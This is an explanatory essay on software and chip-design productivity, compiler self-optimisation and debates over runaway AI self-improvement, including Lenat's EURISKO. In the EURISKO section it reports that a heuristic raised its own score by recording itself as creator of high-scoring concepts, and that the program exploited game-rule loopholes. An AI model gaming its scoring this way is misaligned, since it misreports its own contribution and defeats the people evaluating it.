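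By 1995, nine years into Brooks's decade, the reports he had gathered were consistent with his forecast. Capers Jones estimated a threefold productivity gain for one COBOL program over an equivalent written ten years earlier without structured methods. Yourdon said he had seen people get fivefold improvements from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco, another consultant, had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold gain, even with all the new techniques together. These are impressions, not controlled measurements, but DeMarco's also counts against Brooks's more hopeful forecast that the innovations of the time would together bring a tenfold gain.

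### The cost in speed

Programmers often accept slower software that is easier to write. In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) called performance the "currency of computing", which programmers can trade for portability and ease of debugging, among other things. Later slides for the course (MIT, 2022) described rising clock speeds as the printing press for this currency until 2004. Programmers could give up some speed each year because the next processor would make up for it.

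*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argued that, with that source of speed gone and transistors close to their minimum size, the most promising gains now lie in software, algorithms and hardware architecture. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), by one of the same authors, gives an example of how much speed there may be to recover. Its program multiplies two tables, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the same size as in the PyTorch line at the beginning.

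| Version | Running time in seconds | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loops in Python | 21,041.67 | |
| The same in Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 |
| The same in C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 |
| C with the loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 |
| Compiler told to optimise the code | 54.63 | 3.3 |
| Further tuning for the processor | 0.39 | 140 |

Altogether, the program became 53,292 times faster, going from nearly six hours to less than half a second. Python's interpreter does a lot of extra work for each multiplication, and moving to C removed that work. The next gain came from changing the order of the loops. C stores a table row by row, but the original loops read the second table down its columns, so each number was 4,096 places away from the last. The processor fetches neighbouring numbers together, so it used one from each fetch and wasted the rest. With the loops reordered,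 the program does the same arithmetic but reads along the rows. Gu uses this example in *Algorithm Engineering*, a lecture based on the MIT course, to explain why loop order matters for the cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor.

The optimisation setting lets the compiler do more work to produce fast instructions. The further tuning in the last row mainly divides the work among the processor's cores, cuts the tables into tiles (as in the PyTorch example), and uses vector instructions, which carry out several multiplications at once.

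Switching from Python to C accounts for only a small part of the total speedup. It made the program 18 times faster, and tuning the C program made it another 2,960 times faster. C is itself an abstraction layer, and it hides the cache and the vector instructions from the programmer.

Few programs have this much to gain. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), by the developers of PyPy, a faster version of Python, warns that Python is completely unsuited to matrix multiplication and that the results will be very exaggerated. In practice, a Python programmer would call a library. Slides by FastCode (2024), a group that publishes lectures on performance engineering, show the hand-tuned program running about as fast as Intel's library. *Basic linear algebra methods for quantum problems* (2026) notes that plain code is slower than such libraries even when both follow the same algorithmic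 steps. A programmer can therefore get nearly all the speed back with a one-line library call, if an expert has already tuned that exact operation.

How much a layer slows a program depends on the layer's design. *Best practices for HPM-assisted performance engineering on modern multicore processors* (2012) compares several ways of multiplying large matrices in C++. Two hid each number behind so much abstraction that the compiler produced bloated code that handled the numbers one at a time. Eigen3, a better-designed library, recognised the whole expression and reached 76 per cent of the speed of Intel's library, with equally simple code for the user.

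The slow layer may also be an unexpected one. In an image-processing test in *Machines are benchmarked by code, not algorithms* (2013), a C program ran about 10 times faster than one in the more abstract language Haskell. Replacing the C program's image-reading library with basic operating-system calls made it another 40 times faster, a larger speedup than the change of language gave.

Tuning takes expert labour, and much of it has to be repeated for new hardware. *The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) tunes a four-line matrix multiplication until it reaches almost half of the machine's theoretical peak, but the code becomes more specialised and harder to maintain or move to another machine. The hardware also limits the gains. Schardl's figures imply that his final program uses about 42 per cent of its machine's peak, so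 perfect code would be only about 2.4 times as fast. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts in its abstract that improvements in software and architecture will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Tuning a program gives a one-time gain, though people can keep finding new programs to tune for a long time.

### When the details show through

The column-reading program gave the right answer, but to find out why it was slow, a programmer had to know how the processor fetches memory. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software company founder, called such cases leaky abstractions and argued that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some degree. One of his examples was reading a large table in the wrong direction. Another was TCP, the rules computers use to send data reliably over an unreliable network. Programs that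 use TCP can usually ignore lost data because TCP resends it, but resending doesn't help if someone cuts the cable.

Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning. A programmer can build a website without understanding networks or databases until something goes wrong in one of them, and then has to learn about the layer that was supposed to hide it. Each added layer is another place where such a fault could occur. His "law" generalises from examples and doesn't give the frequency of leaks, which matters most for productivity. Few programmers ever have to inspect the instructions their compiler produces. A layer that leaks once a year can still save a great deal of time.

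### Upkeep and shared faults

Layers also need maintenance. Meir Lehman studied this at IBM using the records of OS/360, the operating system whose development Brooks had managed. His paper *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) describes several regularities that he called laws. According to the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting a program that they use in the real world, or it becomes less and less useful. According to the law of increasing complexity, each change makes the program more complicated unless somebody works to simplify it. These are observations about large systems, not laws like those of physics. The second is also hard to disprove, because if a program stays simple, somebody may have worked to simplify it.

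Still, maintenance can limit how much a team gains from writing code faster. Suppose ten programmers can write ten units of software a year, and each existing unit takes a tenth of a programmer's time to maintain. As their software grows, they have less time for new work, and at 100 units maintenance takes all their time. A tool that doubles their writing speed but leaves maintenance unchanged does not raise this limit. After one year, the team has 1.9 times as much software as it would have had without the tool. After ten years it has 1.4 times as much, and after twenty only 1.1 times. If the tool also halves the work of maintaining each unit, the limit rises to 200. So a short trial that measures only new code could greatly overstate how much the tool will help the same team a decade later.

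Shared components move some of the upkeep to other people, who may stop doing it. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu, a programmer in a dispute over the name of one of his packages, removed all of them from npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript components. One package, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added spaces or other characters to the start of a text until it reached a given length. Many widely used tools depended on it, often through other packages, and developers around the world suddenly couldn't build their software. The company that ran npm restored left-pad within hours and later restricted such removals. Most programmers could have written those lines in minutes, so reusing them saved little work for the risk it brought.

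Log4Shell, a security flaw that became public in December 2021, was far more serious. It was in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events such as failed logins. The library replaced certain strings of text in a message with information from elsewhere. An attacker could type such a string into a login form, for example, and when the application recorded the failed login, Log4j would fetch the attacker's program from another computer and run it. The flaw had been there since 2013. Many organisations first had to find out whether they used Log4j, because it had often come as part of another component.

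Information hiding helped cause this problem. A programmer who asked Log4j to record a line of text had no reason to think about code from the internet. But the fix could spread through the same layers, because the Log4j developers could repair the library once and everyone else could install the new version. If each company had written its own logging code, no single flaw would have exposed so many of them, but there would have been many more flaws to find.

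### Would brittle software hold back AI?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that problems like these would prevent a runaway improvement in AI. He was replying to people who expected ever-faster chips to produce machines that would design their own successors. He objected that someone would first have to write the software to start that process, and people had shown no sign of being able to. He blamed what he called the brittleness of software, which "breaks before it bends", so a tiny error can stop a whole program.

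He thought that faster chips would not solve this, because the problems grow too. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files, while his new, much faster one took all night. Many algorithms need more than twice as long to process twice as much data, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of reading from disks. Bigger programs also contain more old code whose parts don't quite fit together, and programmers in a hurry make this worse.

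Lanier observed that applications change quickly on top of operating systems that change slowly, and claimed that "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". For example, germs soon become resistant to a drug but take a very long time to evolve into owls. If this is a general rule, a program that improves itself quickly would soon be limited by the slower layers beneath it. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier also questioned whether the exponential trends in Kurzweil's forecasts were real or came from selecting convenient milestones.

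In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier that complex software need not be brittle, citing programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients. He blamed slow user interfaces on users who kept demanding more features. He also argued, against Lanier, that people could build AI without programming intelligence "link by link", by using self-organising methods such as neural networks, which can develop complex behaviour that the designer has not specified or predicted. He admitted that these methods were not an easy shortcut. His main plan was to work out the brain's methods and copy them, and he expected detailed models of all its regions within thirty years.

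Lanier repeated in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that software was the only informational structure known to break before it bends. Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, answered in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a single mutation in certain genes can drastically affect a fruit fly. His example weakens Lanier's comparison with nature, but it doesn't show that software is less brittle than Lanier claimed.

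Kurzweil was mostly right about how people would build AI. The systems that now write code are neural networks, which gain their abilities through training rather than line-by-line programming. Training usually adjusts their weights by small amounts, so one slightly wrong weight rarely causes the sudden failure that one wrong character can cause in ordinary code. Lanier's rule about layers has also held up badly. AI companies have trained models with very different abilities from one generation to the next while still using Linux and Python, which were both already in use when he wrote.

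Kurzweil favored reverse-engineering the brain region by region, but the developers of these models did not build them that way. Lanier was right that ordinary software would stay fragile, as left-pad and Log4Shell showed. AI developers still depend on such software for their frameworks, drivers and data systems, and their models write ordinary code, which one wrong character can still break.

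## Why did compilers that compile themselves not lead to runaway improvement?

People were planning to speed up progress with tools that build better tools long before Lanier and Kurzweil argued about it. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a proposal to use computers to make people better at solving hard problems. He wanted a whole way of working in which people would combine their hunches with better concepts, notation, methods and powerful machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015).

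Engelbart's team built tools, used them to build better ones, and so on. He called this bootstrapping, a looser use of the word than with compilers. In San Francisco in 1968, the team showed about 1,000 computer professionals a system with hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen. But progress outside the team did not follow his plan. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) opens with a speaker at a Stanford symposium remarking that industry still hadn't figured out how to use ideas Engelbart had 30 years earlier.

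In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked why this had not happened. He imagined a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to make further improvements, and advances so quickly that it can more or less take over the world. He wrote that Engelbart had come closer to trying this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart never claimed that his team could outpace everybody else, but the team was skilled, it started early, and he had a remarkably accurate idea of what computers would be good for. His team therefore looked like a good candidate for a runaway lead, if such tools can produce one.

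Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who believed a machine might one day improve itself very fast, replied that Engelbart's tools left most of the work to people. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. By Amdahl's reasoning, the real gain would be 2 per cent, because the writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments.

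Yudkowsky added that a small team gets most of its progress from outside and can't easily keep its own ideas to itself. If the team produces only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, making its staff 50 per cent more productive raises its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. There may also be more ordinary reasons. One reader pointed out that Engelbart's team had expected people to learn to type on a one-handed keyboard by pressing several keys at once, but hardly anyone did.

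### Running an optimising compiler on itself

Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, which rearranges a program's instructions to make it run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can optimise itself. It might seem that the optimised compiler could then optimise itself again, and so on without end.

Suppose programmers compile a new optimising compiler with an old one that doesn't optimise. The new compiler produces fast code but runs slowly itself, so they use it to recompile its own source and get a copy that also runs fast. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the fast copy applies exactly the same optimisations as the slow one. Recompiling again therefore changes nothing more, as with the compiler for N earlier.

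Yudkowsky noticed an exception, which is that some compilers might run out of time before they have searched through every possible optimisation. A faster copy of such a compiler would get through more of them and so produce faster code, including a faster copy of itself. He supposed that the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. In the second round the compiler does 1.2 times as much searching, so the result is 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent faster than the original. The third round gives 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent, and later rounds approach 25 per cent without passing it.

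The increases are 20, 4, 0.8 and so on, each a fifth of the one before. More generally, let g be the first gain, in percentage points, and let k be the number of further points that each point gained brings in the next round. The total gain after n rounds is

G = g + kg + k²g + … + kⁿ⁻¹g.

Multiplying every term by k gives

kG = kg + k²g + … + kⁿg.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only two terms on the right, so G − kG = g − kⁿg, and therefore

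G = g × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k), unless k is exactly 1.

If k is between 0 and 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total approaches g / (1 − k). With g = 20 and k = 0.2, that is 20 / 0.8 = 25. If k is 1, every round adds another g, so the total is n × g. If k is above 1, each round adds more than the one before. Physicists also use k for nuclear chain reactions, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

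The table gives the total gain over the starting speed, in per cent, when the first round brings 20 per cent.

| Rounds | k = 0.2 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 54 | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | 25 | 130 | 200 | 319 |
| 20 | 25 | 176 | 400 | 1,145 |
| 50 | 25 | 199 | 1,000 | 23,278 |

After three rounds, the last three columns are still fairly close, though one of them will never pass 200 per cent. The first few rounds are therefore poor evidence of which column applies, as with the growth rates compared earlier. The formula also leaves out how long a round takes, but when k is below 1, faster rounds only mean reaching the same limit sooner.

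In a real process, k is unlikely to stay constant. Yudkowsky himself called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic. If a compiler tries the most promising optimisations first, each extra hour of searching should bring a smaller gain than the one before.

### How quickly have compilers improved?

People also improve compilers by inventing new optimisations, and this has been slow too. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Proebsting's law, advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years.

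*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains where the 18-year figure came from. Proebsting assumed that turning on a compiler's optimisations makes a program about four times faster, and that researchers had been working on compilers for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, so each took 18 years. Scott adds that Proebsting chose these round figures so that the 18 years would resemble the 18 months often quoted for Moore's law.

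Scott then measured how much optimisation sped up two standard sets of test programs on a workstation. The average speedup was 3.3 times for programs that work mainly with whole numbers, such as a compiler and a text-processing language, and 8.1 times for scientific programs, which calculate with decimal fractions. The speedup for scientific programs ranged from 3.5 to 17.3 times. Scott dated the start of research to 1955 and so spread these gains over 45 years.

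His method uses a modern compiler with its optimisations turned off as a stand-in for an early one. As he points out, it still does some work to produce good code, so the comparison probably understates progress. The scientific result may instead overstate progress, because Scott took the fast times from the manufacturer but produced the slow versions with a different, free compiler. Some of the 8.1 may therefore reflect the difference between the two compilers.

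*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post, compares two versions of the LLVM compiler, 2.7 from 2010 and 11 from 2020, by using each to compile an 8,500-line library that processes three-dimensional shapes. Proebsting's law predicts that code from the newer compiler would run 1.5 times as fast. It was mostly 10 to 20 per cent faster, and slightly slower in a couple of tests. The post suggests changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing.

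| Evidence | Years covered | Speed-up from compilers | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 36 | 4 | 18 |
| Scott, whole-number programs | 45 | 3.3 | 26 |
| Scott, scientific programs | 45 | 8.1 | 15 |
| *On Proebsting's Law*, LLVM | 10.5 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 40 to 76 |

The LLVM test was one evening's work on a single library that its programmers had already tuned by hand, which probably left less for a compiler to improve. But all four figures are far below the rate for hardware. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, put the growth in processor performance at 40 to 50 per cent a year over three decades, while Scott's averages come to less than 5 per cent a year.

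The blog post also reports that, with the usual optimisations on, LLVM 11 took 2.2 times as long as LLVM 2.7 to compile the same code. These numbers allow a rough estimate of k for a real compiler. Suppose the extra compiling time was the only reason the code ran about 15 per cent faster. A compiler that was itself 15 per cent faster could do 15 per cent more searching in the same time. If each 2.2-fold increase in searching continued to add 15 per cent more speed, this would make its output about 2.5 per cent faster still. That puts k at about a sixth, close to the 0.2 that Yudkowsky made up. The true value is probably lower, because the LLVM developers also spent those ten years writing new optimisations, which the extra time alone would not have produced.

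Proebsting concluded from his law that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity than on optimisation. Scott mentions a reply by another researcher, Bill Pugh, that the two overlap, since a good optimiser lets programmers use convenient high-level features without slowing their programs. For example, it can insert the code of Parnas's small functions where they are called. By analogy with Proebsting's law, *Yannis's Law*, a programmer's web page, proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years, the same figure as Kurzweil's. The claim is meant to provoke rather than predict, so the agreement doesn't add much evidence. But if it is even roughly right, the productivity of the people who write compilers has been growing faster than the speed of the code their compilers produce.

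### EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules

An optimising compiler can't change its own methods, but Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built a program, Eurisko, that could. It grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), which he finished in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections of objects, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. Johnson (1984) describes two of these heuristics in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. One was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

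After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce mostly rubbish, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat believed that the heuristics no longer fit because he had written them for sets and the program was now working on numbers. He added some new ones by hand, and the results improved slightly.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was supposed to find such heuristics itself. It stored each one in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic could examine and modify any other heuristic, or itself. AM had made its discoveries by making small changes to short definitions written in LISP, which is so close to mathematics that the result was often another sensible mathematical idea. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that when he tried the same changes on heuristics, the results were almost always useless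 or worse. He therefore broke each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and its actions, so that changing one part would usually give a new rule that still made sense.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 features to choose, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every combination. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game. It then spent 1,300 hours of computer time designing fleets, simulating battles between them and trying to work out general rules from the results.

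Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the tournament rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a different fleet. Some of its general design rules still applied, including one to choose solutions that are nearly extreme.

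Lenat acknowledged that many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For example, under the game's 1981 rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough, a clever way to win the game but not much use in naval design.

Lenat also reviewed the results about every 12 hours, removing bad rules and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. The tournament wins are therefore good evidence that people and programs can work well together, but weaker evidence that a program can improve itself.

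EURISKO did improve its own rules a little. In mathematics it started with about 200 concepts, examined another thousand over about 500 hours, and rated 200 of them as interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse operation before using it at all. But none of the powerful ones was specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. EURISKO also worked on three-dimensional chip components, and Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported that three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules. According to Johnson, the best way to build one of its memory cells was on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist in it.

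Changing EURISKO's own workings caused more problems. Lenat had stored its control code in a form the program could modify, but its attempts always produced bugs. Johnson describes a heuristic that did nothing useful but kept raising its own score by finding high-scoring concepts and recording itself as their creator.

Lenat thought EURISKO had failed to improve its control code because it didn't know enough about programming or learning. He suggested that it found no powerful rules in elementary mathematics because so many great mathematicians had already searched there. Above all, he believed that a discovery program's success depends on how it represents its ideas. Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics had turned out to be much harder than anyone had first realised. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded from this work that the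 form of a representation must correspond closely to its meaning. A self-improving program would have to maintain this correspondence as its discoveries took it into new subjects, but in EURISKO's case Lenat had redesigned the representation himself.

Yudkowsky considered EURISKO more recursive than either people or evolution because it could modify even the rules that modified its rules, but each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement. He thought the program lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad options. Its changes were either random or the product of simple rules. When a reader complained that he had ignored Lenat's own theory, Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his essay titles.

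Lenat then did roughly that, spending decades on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, he first intended Cyc as a source of knowledge for EURISKO.

The two explanations are compatible, but Lenat's gives more detail about the mechanism. He also noticed that a new heuristic takes about ten times as much effort to test as an ordinary concept, because testing it can mean generating and testing a dozen concepts with it. So improving EURISKO's methods took much more work than improving its fleets. Outsiders had little chance to find out which obstacle mattered most, because Lenat's code did not become available until his death in 2023, according to the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong.

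### Do people and their tools form a loop that improves itself?

Yudkowsky had suggested, meaning to be generous, that a computer gives its user a 10 per cent advantage on some problems. Hanson thought this greatly underestimated tools, and asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. The programming records support Hanson, since even FORTRAN cut the Service Bureau's cost per instruction to a quarter. Yudkowsky replied that only the part of a gain that goes into better tools counts towards k. He had no measurement of that part, and the Service Bureau's figure doesn't provide one, because the Bureau was not using FORTRAN to build compilers.

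Other readers said he was looking at too small a loop, since computers help people write better editing programs, which help people design better computers. Engineers could not place two billion transistors on a new processor without the processors they already had. One commenter asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive, when many inventions let people deliberately improve things they previously had to accept. But the commenter conceded that such inventions had very rarely changed the overall rate of growth.

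In his 2021 *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the self-compiling compiler as an example of a program that improves itself once, after which a person has to write something better. He accepted that civilisation as a whole improves itself, because people use one another's inventions to make new ones, but he thought that computers could not keep that improvement going without people.

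The formula for k helps explain how the wider loop can be real without running away. Suppose a new idea from people brings a gain of g, and tools turn each gain into a further gain k times as large, with k below 1. The idea is eventually worth g / (1 − k), which is twice g when k = 0.5 and ten times g when k = 0.9. Progress then continues as long as people keep having ideas, and tools may make it much faster, but it would stop soon after people stopped.

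From the outside, this could look just like a system with k above 1, because the number of programmers, spending on software and computer speed all rose over the decades when compilers improved.

One reader pointed out that neutrons in a nuclear reactor cause further fissions automatically, whereas office workers mostly use better tools for other work, such as payroll. If all of them worked on improving tools, even a 10 per cent gain might be enough to keep the improvement going. Engelbart's team put its gains back into its tools, but it was tiny compared with the rest of the industry.

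Yudkowsky agreed that humanity was improving very fast compared with the rest of nature, but he wanted to know whether one machine could improve that fast compared with humanity. He argued that this would require the machine to take over as much as possible of the work that drives progress, because any work left to people outside the loop lowers k. Part of Hanson's objection still holds. If millions of people who all buy the same tools do most of the work in the loop, everyone may speed up together without anyone getting far ahead.

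The compiler case shows only that a program which always applies the same methods can't get better ones by running on itself, however fast it becomes. Existing compilers can use data from a program's actual runs to choose among their optimisations, which brings worthwhile but modest speed-ups. But people still wrote the list of optimisations and the rules for choosing among them.

The proof doesn't apply to a tool that could read the compiler's source, invent an optimisation and add it. Recompiling would then produce a different program, and the tool might repeat this many times. Even so, its improvement might not run away. Researchers have been inventing optimisations since the 1950s, with small annual gains, and a tool that took over their work could meet the same diminishing returns. Better optimisations would also help the tool only by making it run faster, unless it could improve how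 it invents them.

EURISKO could sometimes do that and still stalled, but it worked with hundreds of rules on personal computers of the early 1980s, and it knew very little about programming. The best current models are able to program for themselves and improve the code they produce, as Scientific American reports in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, so they are free of at least the limitation that Lenat blamed for EURISKO's failures with its own control code. For these models, k has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the compiler argument or from EURISKO's record.

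## What happened when computers began to help design computers?

Chip designers have used their own products to design new ones since the 1970s, longer than almost anyone else. Their design programs run on the computing power that their chips provide. If using a tool to build its successor were enough to cause runaway improvement, it should have happened in chip design.

### From drawing shapes to writing code

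A chip is a stack of thin layers, and its basic switches, called transistors, form where certain shapes in those layers overlap. In the early 1970s, engineers worked out the position of every shape, and technicians cut the patterns by hand from sheets of plastic film. This was barely manageable for Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, which had about 2,300 transistors.

Standard cells removed most of the drawing that chip designers had to do. A specialist lays out each cell, a small circuit, once and puts it in a library for reuse. A typical cell contains a gate, which performs one logical operation, such as outputting a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The cells have the same height, so they fit together in rows. A place-and-route program decides where each one goes and draws the wires between them.

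From the late 1980s, many designers could also stop choosing the gates. In Verilog, a hardware description language, they write lines such as

`sum <= a + b;`

This means that at the next tick of the chip's clock, a small memory called `sum` should store the total of `a` and `b`. A logic synthesis program then picks an adding circuit and builds it from cells. One common circuit uses 28 transistors for each binary digit, so adding two 32-digit binary numbers takes about 900. The Verilog line doesn't specify the circuit, cells or transistors, just as the PyTorch line at the beginning doesn't. Engineers call this style of design register-transfer level, or RTL.

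Designers can also reuse whole blocks. A company that makes phone chips can license a finished processor design from Arm and connect it to its own circuits through a standard interface. Chip designers therefore have something like McIlroy's catalogue of parts, though many of the parts are very large.

For a long time, designers still had to know a particular factory's process well. In their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox replaced the factory's detailed requirements with a few simpler rules stated in multiples of one length, λ (lambda). A wire had to be at least 2λ wide in one layer, for example, and 3λ in another. When a factory learned to make finer lines, λ shrank and the same drawing could still work.

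These rules were an interface between designer and factory. In 1979 Conway's group collected student and research designs from about a dozen universities over a computer network, arranged for a factory to make them together, and sent back the chips within weeks. TSMC, founded in 1987, built a business on making chips that other companies designed. Nvidia, whose processors train many AI models, could therefore grow without owning a chip factory.

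As transistors have shrunk, the interface has hidden less of the physical detail from designers. According to ITRS's *Design* (2001), part of an industry forecast called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, effects that designers could once ignore, such as interference between neighbouring wires, had begun to affect whether a design worked. Abstraction also reduces efficiency. ITRS put the difference between custom circuits and software on a general-purpose processor at 10,000-fold or more, in measures such as calculations per unit of power.

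### A 300-fold gain, on paper

The roadmap's design group asked the research firm Gartner/Dataquest to estimate how much each advance had raised designers' output. The estimates start from 4,000 gates per designer per year in 1990, counting four transistors to a gate. The table uses the longer series in ITRS's *Design* (2011).

| Year | Advance | Gates per designer per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
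| 1990 | RTL design begins | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Design teams run place-and-route themselves | 5,550 | 1.4 times |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 9,090 | 1.6 times |
| 1997 | Reuse of blocks of up to 75,000 gates | 40,000 | 4.4 times |
| 1999 | Reuse of blocks of up to a million gates | 56,000 | 1.4 times |
| 2001 | One set of tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | 1.6 times |
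| 2003 | One set of tools for checking RTL designs | 125,000 | 1.4 times |
| 2005 | Modelling at a level above RTL | 200,000 | 1.6 times |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks of over a million gates | 600,000 | 3 times |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on a chip | 1,200,000 | 2 times |

Productivity rose 300-fold, or about 31 per cent a year, up to 2011. The three reuse steps account for a factor of about 18 and everything else for about 16, so reuse produced more than half of the gain in proportional terms. The growth rate fell from 33 per cent a year up to 2001 to 29 per cent over the next ten years.

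ITRS used these figures to estimate what a chip would have cost to design without the advances. In 2011 the hardware of a typical chip for portable consumer devices cost $25.7 million to design. Without the tools and methods introduced since 1993, the estimate is about $7.7 billion. That is 300 times as much because it assumes that designers would still be working at their 1990 rate. The chip had 48.9 million gates, so it would have taken about 12,000 designer-years instead of 41. A company would have made a simpler chip rather than pay that much, so the estimate doesn't show how much companies actually saved. The claim that open source saves companies trillions has the same problem.

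There are also reasons to doubt the 300. Gains of 38.9 and 63.6 per cent each appear twice in the series, which looks more like rough judgement than separate measurement. The 2001 edition forecast a gain of 37.5 per cent for 2003 from an "intelligent testbench", a program that would divide a design into parts and choose how to check each one. In the 2011 edition, ITRS moved the testbench to 2012 but kept the 37.5 per cent for 2003 and credited it to a simpler set of tools. A Japanese industry group put designers' output in 1999 at 6 to 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure. The estimates are still good evidence that design became much more productive, though they are a poor guide to the exact amount.

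### Where did the gain go?

Designers needed a large gain in productivity just to keep up with manufacturing. In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 per cent a year and design capability by only about 20 per cent. At those rates, the number of designers needed to use a whole chip would grow almost fivefold in ten years. The industry called the difference between the two rates the design productivity gap.

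Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, said that the industry never felt the effects of such a gap. A 2020 survey by Wilson Research and Mentor, a maker of design tools, supports this. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, the survey found that chips had become more complex and design times shorter, while team sizes stayed about the same. The article attributes this to more reuse and better tools. But Collett (2010), in *The rise and fall of productivity*, found that productivity was falling relative to complexity and that teams were steadily growing. Collett ran Numetrics and had been measuring design productivity for more than ten years. The accounts cover different periods, and the gap may have opened for some companies and not for others.

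The roadmap's own examples are closer to Foster's view. Its 2001 example chip had 3 million gates and took about 33 designer-years. The 2011 example had 16 times as many gates but took only a quarter more work. Some of the work had moved elsewhere, though, as Amdahl's formula predicts. Software for the 2011 chip cost another $14.1 million, and between 2007 and 2010 the software had cost more than the hardware. As early as 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many people checking designs as producing them.

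Companies also used the gain to design bigger chips instead of finishing projects sooner. The 2001 ITRS targets required designers to produce 98 times as many transistors a year by 2016, but the time to design a new chip was expected to fall only from twelve months to nine.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Better design tools could still have made the whole industry advance faster with the same number of people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined how many people that progress took. They treated growth as the product of two terms:

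growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the growth rate is easy to find, because Moore's law held for decades. The economists estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing chip firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by the same factor, or roughly 7 per cent a year.

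The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found this an odd way to judge productivity. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so one more doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first had. The earlier version of the study he was responding to put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, so by his measure each researcher was adding over a million times as much density as before.

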